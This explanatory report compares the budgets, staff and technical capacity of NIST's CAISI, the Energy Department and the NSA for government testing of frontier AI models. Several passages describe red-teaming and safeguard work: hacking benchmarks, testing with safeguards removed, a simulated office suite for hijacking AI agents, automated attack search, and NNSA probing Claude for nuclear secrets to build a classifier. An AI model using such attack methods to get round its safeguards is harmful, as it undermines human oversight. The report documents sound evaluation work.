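# Budget, staffing and technical capacity in the dispute over which US agency should test frontier AI

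## Which agencies are competing to test frontier AI, and what does testing require?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. US government scientists run structured tests, called evaluations, on these models, often before public release. Evaluations measure what a model can do, for example in hacking or weapons-related chemistry, or how well its safeguards hold up. Companies take part voluntarily, and several agencies each do part of the testing. Since spring 2026, officials and lawmakers have disagreed openly over which agency should lead.

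The Commerce Department's contender is a small center at its measurement and standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center opened as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in fall 2026. It signs agreements with AI companies, tests their models for risks such as hacking and chemical weapons, and compares Chinese models with American ones. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

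The Energy Department runs 17 national laboratories, some of which do classified nuclear weapons work. It also contains the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons. In AI testing, the department specializes in nuclear and radiological risk, the chance that a model could help someone build a nuclear bomb or a device that spreads radioactive material. The laboratories also give CAISI technical help.

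The third contender is the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's codebreaking, eavesdropping and cybersecurity agency. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the NSA was testing Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic had held back from full release because of its hacking ability. Since June 2026 the NSA's director has had the formal power to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to fall under a special government review. The Treasury Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, share the job of setting up that review.

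### What an evaluation needs

In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published the results of a joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The write-up, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is detailed enough to show what an evaluation requires.

Testers need access to a model, preferably before release, while the developer still has time to fix any flaws they find. They also need a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which companies often give CAISI. If a model refuses a dangerous request, testers can't tell whether it could have carried it out. Testers had limited access to Kimi K3. Its maker, Moonshot AI, put the model online on July 16 and planned to release the weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own machines, by July 27. In the meantime, the way Moonshot hosted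 the model meant the two institutes could run only some of their hacking tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability relied on a single benchmark and had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

Testing also requires people who can design tests, run them and interpret the results. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the ExploitBench benchmark from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets from crashing the program toward taking control of it. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. For a second test, experts had built a simulated company network of about 20 machines with a 32-step route through it, which would take a skilled human attacker roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3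 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Testers then have to judge what such scores mean. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so they concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone gives it initial access. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI described consistent testing methods as only beginning to emerge.

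Tests of this kind also use computing power. The institutes gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at the network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A token is the small chunk of text that a model reads or writes at one step. One model could therefore use up to a billion tokens on one test, and an agency would need several times that to test several models or to repeat its tests each time a company sends a new version.

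Hacking tests can use flaws that are already public. Other subjects require specialists, and some of what they know is secret. CAISI could check how many sensitive biology questions a model's safeguards blocked, as it did for another Chinese model in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). But a tester without a security clearance has no good way to tell whether a model's answer about nuclear weapon design is correct, and cannot write the correct answer into an unclassified test. The security analyst Uren pointed out in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (2026) that no single agency has all the expertise needed.

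Finally, classified tests need secure rooms and computer networks where cleared staff can work with secret material. These protections also matter to the companies, because an unreleased model is a valuable target for theft.

### How Congress pays for it

An agency's budget limits how much of each ingredient it can obtain. Arguments about these budgets often mix different kinds of figures. In June 2026, for example, President Trump told the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, but his order took effect "subject to the availability of appropriations" and provided no money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, noted that the Treasury had made no specific funding request for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027 (October 1, 2026 to September 30, 2027).

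Suppose the president now asks Congress for $20 million for the clearinghouse. This budget request has no force until Congress acts. Congress might pass an authorization, a law that permits the clearinghouse and caps its spending at $20 million but provides no money. The money comes only with an appropriation, say of $12 million. If Congress attaches an earmark directing $4 million of that to a named university's project, the Treasury has $8 million left for its own work.

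### From AISI to the TRAINS taskforce

The Commerce Department created AISI in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, after he signed an executive order on AI safety that October. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, but the institute survived.

By then Biden had divided the testing work among agencies in section 3.3 of an October 2024 national security memorandum, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It made AISI the main government contact for AI developers and put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models for risks in hacking, biology, chemical weapons and autonomous behavior. The memorandum reserved nuclear risk for the Energy Department, according to the law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).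 The department also had to report to the president each year on radiological and nuclear risks from AI, according to the American Institute of Physics' news service, AIP. Lawfare's summary of the text lists cyber threats as the NSA's subject. Hacking therefore fell to both AISI and the NSA from the start, and AISI's role did not prevent other agencies from running tests.

To connect these efforts, AISI set up and chaired a taskforce on November 20, 2024, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The founding members listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* included the Defense Department and the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security and CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. Each member was to contribute experts, equipment and resources to joint tests, which gave the small institute access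 to resources it lacked. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies. ExecutiveGov's *Energy, Commerce Departments Partner on R&D for Safe AI Use* reported that the Energy and Commerce departments had signed a separate agreement under which the national laboratories could give AISI technical support.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI into CAISI. He complained that others had used national security as a pretext for regulation and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The tone changed more than the function, since the center stayed inside NIST and remained the industry's main point of contact, as NIST (2025) told its staff and partners.

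### The "knife fight" and Executive Order 14409

Mythos made the question of who should lead testing urgent in spring 2026, when CAISI was itself unsettled. Officials had reportedly pushed out its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and Chris Fall took over, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

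On May 5 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that gave it access to their models before release. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings and let evaluators from other agencies take part. Within days the announcement disappeared from the government's website. Reuters found the link dead on May 11, and neither the Commerce Department nor the White House gave it an explanation (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). The Washington Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House. The deletion did not cancel the agreements, but they were still missing from NIST's online list of CAISI news in early December.

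The Post's explanation came in a longer story about a fight inside the administration, Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*. One unnamed source in the story calls the contest between Commerce officials and national security aides a "knife fight". The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, had proposed a large center for evaluating AI models under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies. Commerce officials objected that they already had a working center, according to the extracts in MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026). Officials also disagreed about whether testing should stay voluntary. All of this rests on anonymous sources, though the events that followed fit it well.

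Trump called off a planned executive order at the last minute that month. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model, and Trump worried that this would stifle innovation, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a legal think tank.

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model exceeds the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". Developers may offer the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. Nothing in the order may be read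 as creating a mandatory license or approval.

The order does not mention CAISI or the Energy Department. Its closest link to CAISI is a requirement that the three lead agencies consult several officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director. The order did not abolish CAISI or end its agreements with companies, and because it covers only hacking, it does not cover the center's work on biology and chemistry. Three days after the order, Trump issued a separate national security memorandum that told Energy, Defense, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to work with industry on securing AI technology. The Congressional Research Service said this work could include joint testing.

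### CAISI under White House direction

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, asking them to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish where possible (Budd, 2026).

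The halt was either incomplete or temporary. CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17 and its test of another, Kimi K3, on July 23. NIST later posted an item on a third Chinese model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August. CAISI has published no comparable report on a new American model since the order, at least according to NIST's list.

On August 3 the White House said its voluntary testing framework was final. It did not release the document or the measures testers would use, and it gave no starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

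In October the dispute moved from CAISI's publications to its chain of command. The administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce, while a Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. Trump had meanwhile named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate AI policy across the government.

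By November 8 the arrangement was at least partly in effect. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cites two former officials who said CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Fall had resigned after a few months, and NIST's director was acting head of the center, which receives $10 million a year. The center released reports on Chinese models over the summer and has a draft guide to evaluation methods open for public comment until February 22, 2027, so the AP's statement that it had stopped publishing its research is too sweeping.

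At the start of December 2026, CAISI was still officially part of NIST. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it a mandate to lead unclassified evaluations, serve as the industry's main contact, and coordinate with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies. Trump's order assigns the classified measurement of hacking ability to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. A company with a new model that is good at hacking therefore has two places in government to take it, and the public documents do not specify which comes first.

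## How much money, staff and working space does CAISI have?

CAISI's resources are the easier of the two to measure, because it is part of NIST, a civilian agency that publishes its budget. CAISI had roughly 30 staff in August 2026, and Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on it for FY2026. It relies on NIST for offices, hiring and most of its money, so problems at NIST affect it too.

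### Buildings

In March 2024, four months after the Commerce Department created AISI, the Washington Post described mold, leaks and blackouts at NIST. NIST's risk office had already ranked the poor condition of the agency's buildings as the greatest threat to its mission every year since FY2017, according to the National Academies' *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023).

The assessment covered NIST's two campuses, in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado. It used a federal index that compares the cost of repairing a building with the cost of replacing it. A building that would cost $100 million to replace and needs $15 million of repairs scores 85 percent. The Commerce Department's target is 90 percent for research buildings and 80 percent for NIST's other buildings. The assessment found that 63 percent of the research space and 69 percent of the other space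 missed its target. The headquarters building had flooded six times between 2021 and the panel's visit, once from a leak on the 11th floor that reached all but three of the floors below. Researchers told the panel that working around such problems cut their productivity by 10 to 40 percent.

Most of the damage the National Academies described was to delicate physical measurements. In Boulder, scientists built radiation sensors for the Energy Department's Idaho and Los Alamos national laboratories. Dry winter air let static electricity build up and destroy the devices, and the team lost three months before it brought in home humidifiers. In Gaithersburg, a laboratory studying the COVID virus's spike protein overheated because its cooling system dated from 1966, and staff spent about a tenth of their effort recalibrating instruments.

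Testing an AI model depends much less on the room it happens in. It requires electricity, a network connection and computers, which can be in a commercial data center hundreds of miles away. Blackouts and floods disrupt anyone's work, and the panel reported before AISI existed, so its findings can't rule out harm to AI testing. But the evidence suggests that bad buildings mainly harm the physics, chemistry and biology laboratories. They seem to inconvenience CAISI's unclassified testing without preventing it.

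NIST's buildings also need expensive repairs. In 2021, members of the House Appropriations Committee put the backlog of overdue maintenance at $500 million. Congress appropriated $87.8 million for facilities in FY2025 and $128.0 million in FY2026, before earmarks. *NIST Budget Update*, a March 2026 presentation by NIST's budget and planning chiefs (Gates and Szakal, 2026), put the recurring cost of running the campuses at about $57 million a year, which left about $71 million of the FY2026 money for repairs. NIST planned to use part of that to start renovating Gaithersburg's central utility plant and to replace two chillers in Boulder.

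For FY2027 the president again requested $87.8 million. According to the June edition of Gates and Szakal's presentation, NIST would need $53.8 million of that for annual operating costs. The remaining $34 million would cover items such as elevators, roofs and ventilation. At that rate NIST would need about 15 years to clear a $500 million backlog, even if no new repairs were needed.

### Staff

NIST froze hiring in 2024. In February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office, news reports warned that it was about to dismiss around 500 probationary employees, who are recent hires with weaker job protection. The account that pays for NIST's laboratories fell by 225 positions, from 2,675 in FY2025 to 2,450 in FY2026, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. These figures don't separate dismissals from resignations, and they aren't a direct check on the February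 reports because the account excludes some NIST staff, such as those who handle semiconductor subsidies.

Despite this reduction, positions in the AI programs rose from 81 to 93, while every other research program in the account lost some. The largest, which covers basic measurement science and services, went from 1,308 positions to 1,188. The 2025 cuts may have affected individual AI researchers, but by 2026 NIST was planning for a larger AI workforce than before.

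NIST has had trouble filling its positions, however. In FY2025 the people in those 81 AI positions did the work of 67 full-time employees, a shortfall of about 17 percent, the same as in NIST's research account as a whole. In a March 2026 presentation on its AI work, the agency asked its outside advisers how it could speed up the "recruitment of talented AI researchers" (NIST, 2026).

Some of NIST's AI positions are held by people outside CAISI. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs separate AI programs, such as tests of AI-generated images and text. If all of CAISI's roughly 30 people hold NIST AI positions, they fill about a third of the 93.

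The same presentation shows how much work those people had besides their regular tests of American and Chinese models. They built an imitation of Google's office software, filled with thousands of realistic files, to see whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent working inside it. They also built a system that automatically searches for attacks that work against a given model. CAISI also chaired the TRAINS taskforce, wrote guidelines for other evaluators and handled about 400 responses to a request for advice on securing AI agents.

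Partners take on some of CAISI's work. By March the center had agreements with three frontier AI companies. Arrangements with outside groups, such as the think tank RAND and the evaluator METR, gave it private benchmarks and data. Each agreement also takes staff time to manage, which matters more in a small office of 30 people.

Frequent changes of leadership have made this harder. CAISI had at least three heads between spring and midsummer 2026. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Fall left after three months. Arvind Raman then took over as acting head while still running the rest of NIST. The Senate had confirmed Raman, a mechanical engineer, only in May. Companies deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model have reason to care who will be in charge next month, though a director's departure doesn't stop tests already under way.

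### NIST's $1.85 billion

For FY2026 the president requested $831.9 million for NIST, a cut of more than a quarter from the previous year. Congress instead appropriated $1,847.1 million, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's majority presented as a way to maintain American leadership in fields such as quantum science and AI.

Funding for NIST's laboratories fell to $843.9 million from $857.2 million the year before. Earmarks made up $663.2 million of NIST's total budget, more than a third, and account for nearly all of its apparent increase, because the FY2025 budget had none. AIP's *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), a budget tracker, leaves earmarks out of its charts unless otherwise noted.

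The table uses the March and June figures from Gates and Szakal. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the totals include programs for manufacturers.

| Fiscal year and stage | NIST total | Earmarks | Laboratories | Facilities, without earmarks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FY2024, appropriated | 1,460.0 | 303.0 | 857.2 | 87.8 |
| FY2025, appropriated | 1,157.0 | 0.0 | 857.2 | 87.8 |
| FY2026, requested | 831.9 | 0.0 | 707.2 | 87.8 |
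| FY2026, appropriated | 1,847.1 | 663.2 | 843.9 | 128.0 |
| FY2027, requested | 854.0 | 0.0 | 729.2 | 87.8 |
| FY2027, House committee bill | 1,299.8 | 274.6 | 725.4 | 87.8 |

Congress protected NIST from the cut the president wanted, giving its laboratories $136.7 million more than he requested. But the $1.85 billion total overstates what NIST can spend on science, and especially what it can spend on testing AI.

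Earmarks distort the FY2027 figures in the other direction. The White House's Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the president's budget, described its proposed $993 million cut to NIST as reducing "wasteful spending". Two-thirds of that cut comes from not repeating the FY2026 earmarks, and another $175 million comes from ending a program that advises small manufacturers. The laboratories would lose about $115 million, or nearly 14 percent, which is still a serious cut.

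### CAISI's share

In the FY2026 explanatory statement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI and "up to" $10 million on CAISI. The $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could have given the center less. The full amount would be a little over 1 percent of NIST's laboratory funding.

Some accounts put the center's budget at about $15 million. That figure includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs to help agencies update their technology. NIST recorded a $4.3 million transfer from the GSA for "IT modernization" in FY2025. The transfer may be part of the loan, but NIST did not link it to CAISI. When the loan runs out, the center's budget will fall back to its appropriation.

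Funding was not the only constraint, at least in FY2025. Congress appropriated $51.0 million for NIST's AI programs that year, but NIST obligated (legally committed) only $38.2 million. It expected to obligate $70.0 million in FY2026, more than that year's $56.0 million appropriation, which suggests that it planned to use money left over from FY2025. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so they don't show whether CAISI itself underspent. The unfilled positions may partly explain why NIST committed less than Congress appropriated in FY2025.

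The president wants to more than double CAISI's budget for FY2027, but NIST documents differ on the exact figure. Gates and Szakal gave an increase from $11 million to $28 million. The formal budget submission lists a $16 million increase on an $11 million base, for a total of $27 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, also uses the $27 million figure.

The difference probably comes from double counting. NIST's AI programs would grow by $17.0 million in total. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, splits that into $16.053 million to expand CAISI and $0.947 million in adjustments to the existing budget. Adding the adjustments to CAISI's $10 million gives almost exactly the $11 million base, and adding the expansion brings the total to $27.0 million. The presentation seems to have added the full $17.0 million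 to the already adjusted $11 million, which counts the $0.947 million twice. The submission's $27 million is therefore the better figure.

### What the FY2027 increase would buy

NIST would put about $11 million of the increase into rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million into research and published evaluations. It would add 34 positions, more than doubling a staff of 30. The new positions include five AI research scientists, five scientists who specialize in evaluations and two senior experts in offensive hacking. NIST budgeted salaries of $143,913 or $169,279 for nearly all the technical posts. It assumed that the new hires would amount to only 25 full-time employees in the first year because recruiting takes time.

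NIST justified the increase partly by the need to test for chemical and biological threats, but none of the job titles mentions biology or chemistry. Two of the jobs are for "physical scientists", and some of the general research posts could go to specialists in those fields. Even after doubling in size, the center would probably depend on experts elsewhere for much of that testing.

Salaries and benefits for the new staff would cost about $5.1 million in the first year, a third of the increase. Most of the rest would go to outside contracts, services and equipment. The request has no separate line for computing power. It includes $1.8 million for equipment, and NIST could also rent computers through its contracts.

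With an increase of about $16 million, NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in FY2027 and twelve a year by FY2029. Without it, NIST expects to publish four in FY2027, rising to five. These targets understate CAISI's work because many of its tests never become public, and meeting them depends on the White House letting the center publish.

### Congress has yet to decide

In April 2026 a coalition of 26 companies, universities and advocacy groups asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI, but did not specify a target in its letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026). The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on May 13 in a party-line vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than even the president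 had requested. It would also restore the manufacturing program and add $274.6 million in earmarks. If CAISI grows under a budget like that, other NIST research will have to shrink.

In June the House Science Committee advanced an authorization bill that would write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

Senate appropriators released their draft later, on November 12. It provided $81.06 billion for all the agencies in the bill, compared with about $77.3 billion in the House version. The Senate Appropriations Committee's accompanying *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* backed AI research at NIST in general terms. The two chambers would still have to agree on a single bill.

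The government is running on a stopgap law, which generally keeps agencies at the previous year's funding. The House cleared it on September 1, according to *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026), and it expires on December 11. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Congress had not finished the 12 annual spending bills by the end of November and that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. The administration has reportedly suggested one lasting until March 31. If Congress passes it without an exception for CAISI, the center would spend the first half of FY2027 on its FY2026 budget, and the 34 new positions would remain a request.

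## What can the Energy Department and the NSA offer that CAISI cannot?

Both of CAISI's rivals are far larger, but they use most of their people and machines for other work. NNSA's laboratories, factories and other sites employ about 60,000 people, according to the Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2026). That is about 2,000 for every person at CAISI, but most NNSA workers design, build, maintain or guard nuclear weapons. The NSA does not publish its staff numbers. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at the agency's Fort Meade compound in Maryland.

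### Nuclear secrets

The Energy Department's clearest advantage is its secret knowledge of nuclear weapon design. US law treats such information as secret from the moment it exists, no matter who produces it. If a chatbot correctly answers a question about bomb design, the answer may be classified, in which case it should not be kept on an ordinary office computer.

Testers also need to know which answers would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Much of nuclear physics is in university textbooks, so a model that explains fission well has not brought anyone much closer to a bomb, but a single detail about materials or assembly might. A tester who has never worked on weapons could flag the textbook physics and miss that detail. NNSA's counterterrorism program employs people who study improvised nuclear devices, the crude bombs a terrorist group might build, and how to disable them. They are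 well placed to judge where an amateur would get stuck and whether a model's answer would help.

Nuclear security experts also told the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, that progress on nuclear risk is difficult without extensive expertise and access to highly classified information. When the Forum reported this in January 2026, it suggested avoiding the problem by studying the security of nuclear facilities and materials instead of weapon design. The experts counted theft of nuclear material among the gravest dangers, and a tester doesn't need to know how a warhead works to check whether a model would help someone hack into a storage site. So CAISI can do some nuclear-risk testing, though it can't test for help with weapon design.

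### What the department has tested

In April 2024, seven months before the TRAINS taskforce existed, NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning that its specialists tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of the model. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

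After a year of red-teaming, NNSA shared some of its findings with Anthropic so that they could build a safeguard together, according to the company's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. In August 2025 they announced a classifier, an AI system that separates worrying conversations about nuclear topics from harmless ones. It was right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests, and Anthropic was already running it on real conversations, according to the company's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. That figure counts both missed threats and false alarms as errors, so it doesn't show how many dangerous conversations would get through. Still, the classifier is a good example of cleared experts turning secret knowledge into something that people without clearances can use.

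NNSA and Anthropic have not published how much the Claude models knew about building a weapon, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the tests were. The Department of Energy says on an undated web page, *AI*, that its role extends beyond nuclear risk and that it also coordinates assessments of chemical and biological threats across agencies.

In 2026, Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology after the company refused to lift limits on military use. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) raised the possibility that the order would also affect NNSA. It is unclear whether NNSA's tests of Claude continued.

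The department also uses frontier models for its own research, which is separate from testing them. In August 2025 it announced that Los Alamos National Laboratory was running OpenAI models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*. Scientists were using the machine to study how plutonium ages. This shows that a laboratory can host a commercial model on a classified network, as some evaluations would require, but not that anyone tested those models for dangerous abilities.

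### Supercomputers and testbeds

In November 2025 the department ran the three fastest supercomputers in the world, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). They are El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne in Illinois. NNSA uses El Capitan for classified weapons simulations. This ranking measures speed at scientific arithmetic, so it is only a rough guide to how well a machine runs an AI model.

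An agency can do many evaluations without a supercomputer, because the model runs in the company's data center. The agency needs powerful machines when it has to run the model itself, for instance because the test questions are secret.

The department's AI testbeds suit that purpose better than its giant machines. The testbeds are experimental computer systems at seven of the laboratories, ranging from single processors to hundreds of linked computers, and some can handle classified data. Laboratory teams have used them to red-team AI models, and the department makes them available to several other agencies, according to its web page *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*. The undated page still uses CAISI's original name, so the arrangements it describes may have changed.

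### What the budget pays for

Congress appropriated $49.1 billion for the Energy Department for FY2026, more than half of it for NNSA. The same law funded NIST, and Trump signed it on January 23, 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The table gives amounts in billions of dollars for the parts of the department most relevant here.

| Part of the department | FY2026, appropriated | FY2027, requested | FY2027, House bill |
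|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NNSA | 25.4 | 32.8 | about 27 |
| Office of Science | 8.25 | 7.14 | 8.53 |
| Office of AI and Quantum (new) | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last of its FY2027 bills only on November 16, and the FY2027 figures are still proposals.

The budget summary lists no account for testing frontier models, so the money for NNSA's tests presumably comes from a larger program. The most likely one is nuclear counterterrorism and incident response, which received $531 million in FY2026 and would get $686 million under the president's request. How much of that, if any, goes to AI evaluations is unknown.

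The Energy Department's most visible AI funding is for using AI. A 2025 tax and spending law provided $115 million "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI", according to the department's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The much larger Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is meant to double the productivity of American research within a decade. It would connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI systems so that scientists could run experiments and test ideas faster.

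The $1.2 billion request for the new Office of AI and Quantum would pay for supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. The administration wants to take the money from unspent infrastructure funds. The office would also manage the Genesis Mission. House appropriators gave the office nothing, but they proposed more money for AI and quantum research in the Office of Science to support the mission, according to AIP's *The Week of May 18, 2026* (2026). The department's description of the office covers scientific computing and quantum research but does not mention testing frontier models for danger. The department considers its funding too small even for science, and its chief of staff, Carl Coe, said the mission needs "a lot more", FedScoop (2026) reported.

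### Energy's own shortages

The department lost more than 2,700 federal employees after February 2025, mostly through a government-wide resignation program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* (2026). More than a third held jobs essential to making and managing awards, such as grants managers, whose number fell by 47 percent. These losses are weak evidence of a shortage of AI testers, because the analysis leaves out NNSA, and contractors employ most of the laboratories' scientists. But the losses could slow new testing work if it depends on federal staff to arrange contracts and oversee spending.

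The president's request would also cut the Office of Science by 13 percent. AIP puts the cut at 15 percent, apparently because it counts another $150 million the office received in FY2026 from old infrastructure funds. The computing program that runs Frontier and Aurora would lose only 1 percent, while biological and environmental research would lose 54 percent. The biological program works mostly on energy and the environment, but a cut of this size would leave the laboratories with fewer biologists for other work, including tests of biological risk. The House bill would reverse most of the cut.

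AI testing would have to compete with other work for the Energy Department's supercomputers. NNSA needs its supercomputers for the annual assessment of whether the country's nuclear weapons still work. The Office of Science's research facilities, which include its supercomputers, serve more than 38,000 users a year, and the Genesis Mission adds to the demand. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would add a government testing program for advanced AI, but the department's budget summary does not reserve computing time for such tests.

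### What the NSA adds

NSA staff break into foreign networks and help defend American ones, so they can compare a model's performance with attacks that they know work. By August 2026 the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks. It was also evaluating how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to New York Times reporting summarized in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). CAISI's published hacking tests are less realistic because they rely on known flaws and simulated networks.

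The NSA's other specialty is codebreaking, which became more relevant to AI testing in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, according to VandeHei. The companies had not broken it. Judging how serious such a finding is may require knowledge of secret codebreaking methods, which the NSA has more of than any civilian agency.

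Companies can withhold a model under Executive Order 14409, but they can't refuse the NSA's label of "covered frontier model", as a critic of the order pointed out in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The agency may or may not tell a company how its model scored.

The NSA still needs companies to cooperate. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models", but he did not name the companies involved or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. By December VandeHei was reporting that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei did not identify the models or explain how this fits with an officially voluntary program.

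The NSA's access to Anthropic's models has also been unreliable. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the agency was using Mythos in April even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had blacklisted Anthropic. The White House authorized the exception. Parts of the NSA later temporarily lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, because of a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls.

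### The $9 billion request and CISA's losses

Spy agencies also lack the right kind of computing power. In May 2026 the White House approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced chips and the data centers to run them, according to a New York Times story republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. Congress still had to provide the money. In the meantime, the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to buy computing capacity.

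The $9 billion request is a poor measure of how much the NSA can test now. The money is for the intelligence agencies as a group, mainly so they can use AI for espionage, for example to find overlooked messages among intercepted communications. Some of it could help with testing, because the chip shortage had kept the NSA and the CIA from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. But even with the money, new chips would not arrive quickly, because cloud companies would first have to build data centers that meet the security rules for classified work. In May the NSA also had no contract for OpenAI's models.

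CISA, which shares the classified benchmarking task with the NSA and the Treasury, lost about 1,000 people in 2025, close to a third of its staff. CISA knows how hackers attack power companies, hospitals and other civilian targets, so the testing program may have lost expertise that the NSA can't fully replace. The number of departing staff who worked on AI is unknown.

### How much CAISI can borrow

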